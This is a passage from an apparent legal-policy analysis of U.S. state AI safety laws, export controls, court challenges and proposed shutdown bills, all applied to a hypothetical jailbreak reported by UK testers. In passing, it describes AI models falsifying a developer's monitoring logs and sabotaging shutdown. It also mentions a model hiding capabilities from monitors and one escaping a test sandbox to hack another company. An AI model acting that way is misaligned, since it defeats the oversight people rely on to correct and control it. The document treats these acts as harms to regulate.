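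This exclusion makes sense because a company that had to report every successful test for deception might run fewer of them. But it doesn't cover everything that happens during testing. Suppose UK AISI is measuring a model's hacking skill and the model, without prompting, falsifies the logs that the developer uses to monitor it. The testers designed that evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion doesn't seem to apply. The company might have to report a foreign test finding, although it could still dispute that the risk had increased. If the model deceived only UK AISI's own monitoring, the company could also argue that the deception wasn't directed at the developer.

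SB 53 itself contains the best argument for reading the definition more broadly. The legislature wrote that incident reports let the government respond if dangerous new capabilities emerge, and it told courts to interpret the act liberally. A court could use those passages to decide a close case under the fourth category, but it could not easily use them to ignore the word "harm" in the second.

The laws' history also counts against a broader reading. An analysis by the California State Assembly says that amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". New York's original text, as described in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, made a critical failure of a model's technical controls reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The British jailbreak might well have met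 that test. The current definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), matches California's.

### The deadlines for one Monday's news

In the hypothetical case, the British report arrives on Monday, December 7, 2026, when only California's law is in force. The jailbreak isn't a critical safety incident, so the company has no deadline to report it. If it were, the company would have until December 22, six days before the launch.

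All three laws will be in force on Monday, January 4, 2027, a week after the launch. The company's duties that day depend on what it learns when its office opens at 9 a.m.

- UK AISI has found another jailbreak, and nobody has used it. The company doesn't have to report this to any of the three states. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger. A danger that isn't already such an incident doesn't start the clock.
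- During a test of hacking skill, the model falsified the developer's logs. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the company must tell New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, January 7, and California by January 19.
- A terrorist group has used the jailbreak to make a biological weapon, which has killed 60 people. The deadlines for the three states are the same as for the falsified logs. If more people are in imminent danger, the company must also tell a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

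Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the 72-hour window "considerably shorter" than California's. The difference could matter for the falsified logs, because only the company and UK AISI might know about them. After a biological attack, the authorities would probably know about the deaths long before any of these reports arrived, but they might not know that a model had helped.

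### The company's own safety framework

The British finding could still have legal consequences in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before deployment. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for not following its own framework.

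The company's framework may promise not to release a model capable of expert-level help with biological weapons until its safeguards have withstood expert attack. If so, the British report is strong evidence that launching on December 28 would break that promise. The official could point this out to the company or to California's attorney general, who alone can sue for the fine. If the framework promises only to consider the results of outside tests, the company could launch after considering them without breaking its promise.

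SB 53 lets the company decide what these promises say and change them later. The company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If it weakened the framework on the day of the launch, it would have until January 27 to publish the change and its justification.

The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If UK AISI had contributed to those assessments, the developer would have to acknowledge its involvement, but it might leave out a jailbreak found in separate tests. It can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions where possible.

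In the unreleased variant, that report may already be overdue. Giving testers a model mainly so they can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment under SB 53, but giving it to partners for use in their businesses does, so the official should ask what the company's few early partners are doing with the model.

### False statements about risk

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. This ban is narrower than the Federal Trade Commission's rule against deception, which applies to any claim that matters to customers, but California's attorney general doesn't have to show that a customer relied on the statement.

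Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Before the British report, a company that had tested its safeguards carefully could honestly say that they blocked requests for help with biological weapons. Once the company had the report, it would find that statement hard to defend unless it had fixed the problem. It could avoid liability by changing the statement and still launch the model.

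New York and Illinois have almost identical bans. New York's framework duty is slightly stricter, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which leaves more room for vague answers.

### Other ways for a warning to reach the government

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as developers. The law doesn't limit this to Californians, so a British tester could send one. But the reporting form must include a question about why the incident qualifies, and a tester reporting a jailbreak that nobody has used would have no good answer. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

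The tester would also need permission to share the result. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop certain employees from reporting dangers, but UK AISI's staff don't work for the developer, so the law doesn't free them from confidentiality terms.

The developer's own safety staff have better protection. Under SB 53, employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can go to California's attorney general or "a federal authority". They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company can't retaliate, even if no incident has happened. An engineer who thought the company was ignoring a British warning about biological weapons could call the official directly. Illinois offers similar protection, but New York's amended law has no equivalent.

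If a company reports an incident, California's emergency office or attorney general may choose to pass the report to the federal government after strongly considering trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois has almost the same rule. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the new office send reports to "other governmental entities" and doesn't say they must be American. New York could perhaps warn UK AISI about an incident, which California's list of recipients doesn't seem to allow.

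New York could also require earlier warnings. Its office can write rules and consider more reporting requirements that would help with safety and transparency. It might use that power to make developers report any serious jailbreak found by a government tester. A developer could object that the legislature defined incidents mostly by harm, but the rulemaking provision isn't limited to incidents. This may be the easiest way to close the gap under existing state law, though it wouldn't help before December 28.

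### Models below the threshold

The three laws may not cover the model in the British report. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed new information about how the company trains its models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

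The laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A company therefore can't avoid them by dividing its training into stages, and the total for a new version of a model includes the old version's total. The smaller Claude models still fall below the threshold under this way of counting. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish that the company's figures already include reinforcement learning.

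The definitions don't mention computing used for failed experiments or for training a larger model whose answers help teach a smaller one, so that computing probably doesn't count toward the threshold. As developers find more efficient methods, they can build more capable models without exceeding the threshold.

A company becomes a frontier developer by training one model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to its models above that level. If the British testers jailbroke a smaller model, the company wouldn't need a framework or transparency report for it, and wouldn't have to report an attack that used it, even if people died. California and Illinois encourage reports about smaller models but don't require them.

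SB 53's whistleblower rules are an exception, because they protect employees of frontier developers who report dangers from a foundation model of any size. The engineer could still call the official about a model that the company had no duty to report on.

The laws also place no duties on someone who downloads a large model and strips out its safeguards. California and New York define a frontier developer by how much computing the person has used or intends to use, and fine-tuning a copy takes far less than the threshold of 10^26 operations.

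Outsiders can't easily tell which models are covered, because developers usually keep their computing figures secret. The commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable might exceed the threshold while several of the Opus models fall below it. If he is right, SB 53 already applied to Fable 5 when the Commerce Department forced it offline in June. Since this is an informed guess, the official should ask the company for the figure.

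According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said Anthropic had recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. He thought the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently. He also said that relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

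McCandlish's argument is persuasive partly because the change would burden his own company. But a threshold of 10^25 would also go out of date if training kept getting more efficient, and he thinks rules should also depend on what models can do. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the legislature would have to pass them.

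### Whether a state could halt the model

None of the three laws lets a state block a model because a test shows it is dangerous. They provide for fines, and their disclosure rules don't require a company to wait for state approval.

New York's original law was much stronger. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains that it banned deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Willkie (2025) reports that the attorney general could have sought an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. New York might have been able to use a British test report to ask a judge to stop a model's launch. The 2026 amendment removed the ban and the express power to seek injunctions, and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

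Under New York's amended law, from January 1, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. Illinois has a similar rule. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The laws give neither state an express power to reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous, although New York's filing requirement can look like licensing. The main penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

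A state attorney general might still get an injunction under older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop business practices that violate other laws, and SB 53 preserves existing remedies. If the company promised in its framework not to launch a model with a known jailbreak, the attorney general could argue that the launch was an unlawful practice and ask a judge to block it until the company complied.

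No known court decision settles whether this would work. The company would argue that the legislature chose a fine as the remedy for breaking a framework, and it could weaken the case against it by amending the framework before the launch. New York's attorney general can seek injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality in business, but a court might hesitate to restore a power that lawmakers had just removed from the RAISE Act.

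A successful suit in California would still rest on a broken promise, so the state would have no similar case against a company that had promised little, even if its model were just as dangerous.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025) called the signing "defiant".

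The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify especially burdensome state laws, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. It used federal broadband money to pressure states.

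An executive order can't repeal a state law. To stop one of these three, the federal government would need a court ruling or a valid federal law that displaces it. Some bills pending in Congress would displace state laws in this way. No court is known to have blocked any of the three, and a lawsuit wouldn't suspend a developer's duties unless a judge ordered it. California was still implementing its law in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the state's choices.

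A federal suit against these laws would face difficulties. A claim that they burden interstate commerce would be hard to win because they treat developers from every state alike, and in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork production that mostly affected farmers elsewhere (*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*). A claim that federal law already displaces them would also be hard to win because no federal statute sets safety rules for releasing AI models. If the FCC adopted a standard, it might conflict with the state laws, but the commission would first need to show that Congress had given it power over AI models.

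A free speech claim might do better against the requirement to publish frameworks. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies describe how they moderate certain kinds of content (*X Corp. v. Bonta*). A developer could argue that California similarly forces it to publish opinions about risk. Confidential incident reports would be easier to defend, because they mostly concern facts and go only to the government.

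SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a company's agreement with CAISI is a binding contract and requires it to keep test results secret, SB 53 might not require the company to publish them. The terms of these agreements are mostly private, so California could have trouble checking a company's claim that its agreement requires secrecy. New York's amended law has no such exception.

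### Using a federal rule instead

California's SB 53 lets a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard. The state's emergency office first has to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. The developer then tells the office that it will follow the federal version. New York has a similar option but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois lets a suitable federal standard replace the whole state law, but only if the standard also requires independent audits.

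No known federal rule meets these conditions. The Commerce Department never finalized the rule it proposed in 2024 under the Defense Production Act. The White House hasn't published its voluntary testing framework, so California could hardly designate it.

The option could still make federal guidance more powerful. If a developer chooses a designated federal document and then fails to follow it, the developer violates California law, even if the document is not binding by itself. Emil Michael's office is building a system for companies to warn the federal government about jailbreaks. If his office published guidance that covered jailbreaks found by foreign testers and otherwise matched California's rules, the state could designate it. A company that chose to follow the guidance would then have to report the British finding to the federal government or risk a fine from California.

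## Defending an order in court on foreign evidence

Suppose an agency relies on the British report to order a stop to the December 28 launch, and the company sues. The statute the agency used will mostly determine how closely a judge examines the report.

### A reasoned decision on a record

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory power or violates the Constitution. The Act would apply to a Treasury sanctions order, for example, or to an order under a new AI licensing law unless that law included an exemption.

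The leading case on what counts as arbitrary is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court overturned a decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI regulation might fare in court, lists the faults that the Court said would make a decision arbitrary. These are relying on factors Congress didn't intend the agency to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, contradicting the agency's own evidence, and reaching a conclusion too implausible to be a product of expertise. A judge must uphold a reasonable decision even if they would have decided differently.

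The judge normally considers only the reasons the agency gave when it decided and the record, meaning the material it had at the time. Government lawyers can't supply better reasons later. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the record showed that the secretary had made up his mind first and found the reason afterwards. The official should therefore put her evidence and reasoning in writing before issuing the order.

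Courts will give the agency less latitude on the law than on the facts. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges applying the Administrative Procedure Act decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means and no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading.

### Whether a British report is enough

The APA doesn't require American evidence. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug on foreign trials alone if the results apply to American patients, competent investigators ran the trials, and the agency can check the data. UK AISI's competence would be easy to show, and its results would apply in the United States because a model behaves the same way in both countries. An agency that had only read UK AISI's report would have more trouble showing that it had checked the result.

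The company's lawyers would look for differences between the model the British tested and the one about to launch. The testers may have used an early version, or the company may have added a safeguard since. If the agency ignored a fix the company had told it about, the judge could find that the agency failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. A report that says only that the safeguards are weak gives a judge almost nothing to review. The agency needs the prompts, the model version, the number of attempts and successes, and an expert's reasons for thinking the attack would work.

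Britain may have classified some of this evidence. American judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the other side. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two foreign pilots' licenses on security grounds, relying partly on classified material the pilots never saw. The official would need Britain's permission before giving the British report to a judge.

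She should still disclose what she can. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the same court considered a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and rebut it. An unclassified British summary would help meet that requirement. The developer would also be better off than the pilots were, because UK AISI will usually have told it how the jailbreak works.

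### Why export control law is different

The Commerce Department could avoid most of this by sending an "is informed" letter. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from the APA's main rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions that concern penalties. The National Academies noted that the 1979 export law also had this exemption and was then the only major export control statute that did.

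In 2017 BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations for helping to ship aircraft parts and equipment to restricted buyers in France and Pakistan. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle, then sued, arguing that the Commerce Department couldn't hold it liable for helping with violations it didn't know about. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Millett (2022) wrote for the D.C. Circuit that FedEx couldn't sue under the APA and could only claim that the department had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers.

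To win such a claim, a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. There must also be no other way to get review, and Congress must not have expressly barred all review. The court ruled against FedEx and said, quoting an earlier case, "Garden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough."

Eleven days later the court applied this standard in a case about a spinning mill in Xinjiang. The department had restricted exports to the mill over forced labor, and the mill's owners objected that the relevant provision covered threats such as weapons and terrorism, not human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Katsas (2022) found enough authority in a catch-all clause that lets the secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out ECRA, unless the law prohibits it. He added that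 courts owe the executive further deference on national security. Katsas also wrote the September 2026 ruling against Anthropic.

The Xinjiang case weakens several objections to Lutnick's June letter. The company could object that the letter went beyond the "specific exports" in section 744.22. But that section is a regulation, and Katsas doubted that a company can bring an *ultra vires* claim when an agency breaks its own regulations. The objection that Lutnick skipped the public process in section 4817 is stronger, because Congress put that process in the statute. The government might respond by relying on the catch-all clause instead.

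The Remote Access Security Act may not help the company much either. The mill's owners cited a pending bill that would have added human rights to the provision, and the court said an unenacted bill creates no clear command. A judge could think the department is wrong to call access to a hosted model an "export" and still uphold the letter, because the error doesn't violate a clear command in the statute.

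*Loper Bright* came after both rulings. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025) argues that the decision exposes agencies to more litigation when they rely on broad terms like "national security". That may be true in general, but *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA's section on judicial review, one of the sections ECRA excludes. In 2025 the Supreme Court also likened an *ultra vires* claim to a Hail Mary pass, as Millett and Katsas had both done.

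A developer in San Francisco could sue in California instead, but the precedent there is unfavorable. In 2021, 22 states were challenging two rules that moved control of 3D-printed gun files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Courthouse News reported that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, concluded that courts lack authority to review the changes.

The exemption gives officials a bad incentive to choose broad export controls over narrower orders. An order tailored to the danger may face full review under the APA, while an export letter that cuts off every foreign user faces very little review. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had, and a careful government lawyer might recommend it for those reasons.

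### What the company could still argue

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how Legion LegalTech tried to get around the problem with the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, a court considers whether Congress clearly granted a power, while under the *ultra vires* test it considers whether Congress clearly withheld it. No court is known to have decided which should prevail when the Commerce Department uses ECRA against an AI model.

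A company can still bring constitutional claims despite the exemption. FedEx also claimed that strict liability violated due process, and the trial court considered the claim before rejecting it. A developer would have a stronger argument if it had received no notice or chance to respond. Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of a fuller procedure. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has let officials seize diseased food before any hearing, so a court would probably accept immediate action in a real emergency.

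The official has three weeks before the launch, which is enough time to give the company a few days to respond. Acting without a response would be easier to defend if the company were about to publish the weights. If the record suggested that officials wanted to punish the company for its views, the company could claim retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully in California.

The company would need a quick decision, so it would probably ask for a preliminary injunction to suspend the order during the case. It would have to show that it was likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favored it. A judge who had just read about an attack on a hospital would hesitate to let the launch go ahead. So the order could keep the model off the market for months even if the company eventually won.

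A customer can sue if the developer prefers to negotiate. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. But a customer would face the same limits on court review as the developer.

### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment may give the developer its best argument, because courts have treated some software as speech. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, but the panel did not extend this to object code. The ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

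Mark and Scher apply the distinction to AI. They think the algorithms that train and run a model are probably protected, because engineers write and discuss them. They think the weights are probably unprotected, because weights instruct a machine, as object code does, and nobody discusses them one by one. They expect courts to protect a model's answers as the user's speech, though not as the model's.

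They acknowledge the objection that restricting a language model's weights also restricts what people can write and read with them. A building's structural plans have a function separate from its appearance, but a language model's function is to produce language. Their comparison of weights with object code is still reasonable for a file stored on a server. The comparison matters less when an order takes away a hosted model, because Americans also lose access to the model's answers.

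If a court treats the model as speech, ECRA's exemption could hurt the government's case. A license requirement for speech is a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. According to Mark and Scher, a valid licensing scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government must justify any refusal. The panel in Bernstein's case objected to the export rules partly because they set no firm time limit on decisions and didn't allow judicial review, and an "is informed" letter has similar defects.

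### Regulating what the model does

The government would reply that it is regulating a dangerous function, regardless of what the model expresses. Courts have often accepted this argument about software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the program did. In 2008 an Arizona court let the government prosecute an engineer for exporting nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

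Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to a restriction on function, which requires the government to show that the restriction is substantially related to an important interest. If the jailbroken model breaks into computer networks by itself, the comparison with the DVD program is strong. If it writes instructions for a biological attack, a person has to read and follow them, so the danger comes from the content. Mark and Scher call a ban on such instructions "more akin to banning conduct than banning speech", but they accept that the instructions are speech.

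A court might then apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrow restriction. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful methods such as conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack. A British finding about biological weapons would seem at least as serious.

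The company would have a better argument that the order is too broad. An order to block the dangerous answers would be narrow, but an order to cut off every foreign user would also stop people from using the model to debug software and draft letters. The First Amendment therefore gives the official a reason, not found in ECRA, to choose a narrow order.

Mark and Scher think administrative law is a bigger obstacle than free speech to a system of approval before release. In their view, no existing agency has the power to run one, and relying on the Defense Production Act would carry too much litigation risk. They recommend that Congress grant the power explicitly.

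### Turning the finding into evidence

The official can make the British report much more useful by having CAISI reproduce the jailbreak. CAISI should run the original prompts on the version the company plans to launch, then try reworded ones, as CNAS recommends. Rasser proposes a similar 72-hour emergency review and argues that it is feasible because testers would be checking one specific claim about a model they had already studied. If CAISI started on Monday, December 7, it would finish on Thursday, 18 days before the launch. If it couldn't reproduce the jailbreak, the official would have to put that in the record too.

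CAISI should also put the same request to other leading models, including downloadable ones, and try to jailbreak those that refuse. If a free model already gives equally good instructions, keeping the new one off the market protects almost nobody, and restricting one company would be harder to justify. If only the new model can help, the agency has a good reason for singling out its developer.

The agency then needs to say how serious the problem is. The table applies CNAS's four criteria to the hypothetical report.

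| Axis | What it measures | The hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | How many requests and subjects the jailbreak works on | Unknown; the testers got instructions for one serious attack |
| Depth | Whether it works in one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent | Unknown beyond the answers the testers received |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the results are, and whether people could get them elsewhere | High, if other models can't provide the same steps |
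| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Low so far, because only an expert team is known to have it |

CNAS doesn't give a formula for combining the four answers, and the official shouldn't average them, because a jailbreak that works on only one request is still extremely dangerous if that request is for a biological weapon. Unknown answers are a reason to run more tests, but the official needn't wait for the results if what the jailbreak unlocks is dangerous enough.

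The remedy should depend on how easily the attack could spread. If the model will be hosted, few people can repeat the attack and the company can watch for attempts, so a patch and a short delay may be enough. CNAS also suggests limiting access to users who have verified their identities. If the company plans to publish the weights, other experts can work on the model for as long as they like, and one of them could publish the method. The same British result could then justify stopping the upload until the company has fixed the weakness.

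### How a weak record shows

The June order shows what the official should avoid. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and nobody outside the government could tell whether officials had tested Amazon's claim or just believed it. A dated test report would have settled that question, even if most of the report had to stay secret.

The government also acted against only one company. Rozenshtein noted that it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Under *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a single person can bring an equal protection claim for being treated differently from others without a rational basis. The village had demanded a 33-foot strip of Olech's land in return for connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. Mark and Scher think AI developers are highly unlikely to win such a claim, though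 they advise regulators to document why they treated one company differently. An official told a reporter that the other models are weaker, but that remark is poor documentation of the government's reasons.

Lutnick's letter also didn't state what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a model "under criteria the public has never seen". Without a stated condition, the company doesn't know what to fix, and the government can't easily show that it is restricting the model no longer than necessary.

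Any of these weaknesses could help defeat an order under the APA, but under ECRA a judge might be unable to act on them unless they supported a constitutional claim.

The official could avoid the last problem by adding two sentences to her letter. The first would end the restriction as soon as CAISI and UK AISI had tested a revised model and found that the jailbreak and its variants no longer worked. The second would set an expiry date. Rasser suggests requiring a written determination within 30 days. Under that rule, a letter dated December 14 would lapse on January 13 unless the agency had confirmed in writing that the danger remained.

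## Bills that would create a power to block or shut down a model

The official can stop the December 28 launch only by adapting a law that Congress wrote for another purpose. Several proposals in Congress would give the government a power designed specifically to block or shut down a model. These proposals could keep a dangerous model from Americans as well as foreigners, whereas the Remote Access Security Act would only widen export controls.

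How much a proposal would help her depends on whether an agency could act on a foreign test finding, and do so before a model's release, what the agency would have to prove, and what penalty a company would face for disobeying. Two House bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, set out shutdown powers in detail. Neither mentions foreign or allied testers. The British report could not justify an order under the AI Kill Switch Act, but it might under the FRONTIER Act.

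### A kill switch that waits for an incident

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would require large developers to maintain a working way to shut down a model, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous year. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order a company to use these controls.

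The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
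- It pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill's definition of red-teaming matches UK AISI's work almost exactly. So neither the British jailbreak nor a test in which the model disabled its own off switch could trigger an order. The state laws have a similar exclusion for reporting duties, but it makes much less sense for a shutdown power, because testing is meant to find the danger before ten people die.

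*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses two recent incidents. In one, an OpenAI model escaped its testing sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face. In the other, the Commerce Department made what the sponsors call "awkward" use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It isn't clear that the bill covers either. OpenAI could argue that its model was in a structured test, though the sponsors could reply that red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, which the model had left. The order against Fable followed a report of a jailbreak, and nobody has publicly described anything Fable did that would be a covered incident.

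The government could use the bill's emergency power only after an incident has happened. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a supporter, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the bill mentions credible risk only in describing the controls that companies might have to maintain.

The bill's investigative powers might be more useful to the official. The department could subpoena documents and testimony. It could also investigate abroad where the law allows, so it could interview the British testers. The bill doesn't expressly require an incident before the department can use these powers.

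The bill covers companies that offer a system to others through a hosted service or something similar, so it would rarely help before a launch. A company that let a few partners use its unreleased model through such a service might be covered, but one that only published weights might not.

A company that received an order could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. No answer from the department within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

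### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

As introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan lead the bill, which grew out of their draft Great American AI Act. Trahan proposed revisions in November, so the details may change.

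The secretary could act before a launch, or even during training. An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or last only until the company added a particular safeguard. For the model in the British report, the secretary might allow the hosted service to launch on time but forbid the company to publish the weights.

The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as the state laws do, but adds help with a "cyber weapon". Providing working steps for an attack on hospital networks might therefore count as a catastrophic risk, if the attack could do enough damage.

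The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies the word to the risk, not to the harm. Three weeks before a launch, a jailbreak that gets the model to give instructions for a biological weapon seems to meet this definition, because the launch will expose the public to the risk even if nobody is planning an attack yet. The company would argue that "imminent" must mean more, because otherwise the secretary could stop almost any model with a serious weakness. A court could accept either reading.

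The bill doesn't restrict where the secretary's evidence comes from, so a British report could support an order. But if the department had published relevant test methods, it would have to apply them before making its formal finding, so CAISI would probably repeat the British test.

Secrecy could be a bigger problem. If the company asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to give it "all information on which the Secretary relied" and show that adequate evidence supported the order. The bill lets the secretary send Congress a classified annex but makes no similar exception for hearings. If Britain had classified its report, the secretary would need Britain's permission to disclose it, or would have to rely entirely on CAISI's results.

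### The same launch under the FRONTIER Act

Most of the bill's duties would start between 180 days and a year after it became law, but the emergency power has no such delay. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before making the formal finding. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent.

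The launch on December 28 would be illegal. The company would have until December 24 to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to decide. If the company asked on the first day, it would get a decision by January 13. The provisional order would lapse a week after that decision, or on January 28 if the company never requested a hearing.

The secretary would need a written finding and a final order to keep the model off the market for longer. A final order issued on January 13 would last until April 13, and the secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. The company could ask the secretary to lift an order, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

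The order would fix most of the problems with the June letter to Anthropic. It would cover Americans, give reasons and expire. Judges could also set aside a final order as arbitrary, which they probably can't do with an export control letter.

However, courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. That exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish a company for its opinions, which is what Anthropic proved against the Pentagon in California. Fable was offline for about 18 days, so a single provisional order could have lasted for the whole episode without a judge reviewing it.

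### What the FRONTIER Act would leave out

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency power as the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if an official tried to use another law for that purpose.

An official could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that hostile military intelligence services would get the models. A future secretary could cite the same risk and say the order had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The bill would still apply if catastrophic risk were a substantial part of the reason, but the company would have to prove that.

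The bill also uses the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations, so the secretary couldn't issue an emergency order against most of the Claude models released in 2026, however dangerous they were. The clause that rules out other laws wouldn't protect those models either, so the department could still use an export control letter, the least reviewable power, against some of the newest models.

A new under secretary for AI security could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller but dangerous models.

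### Access without a veto

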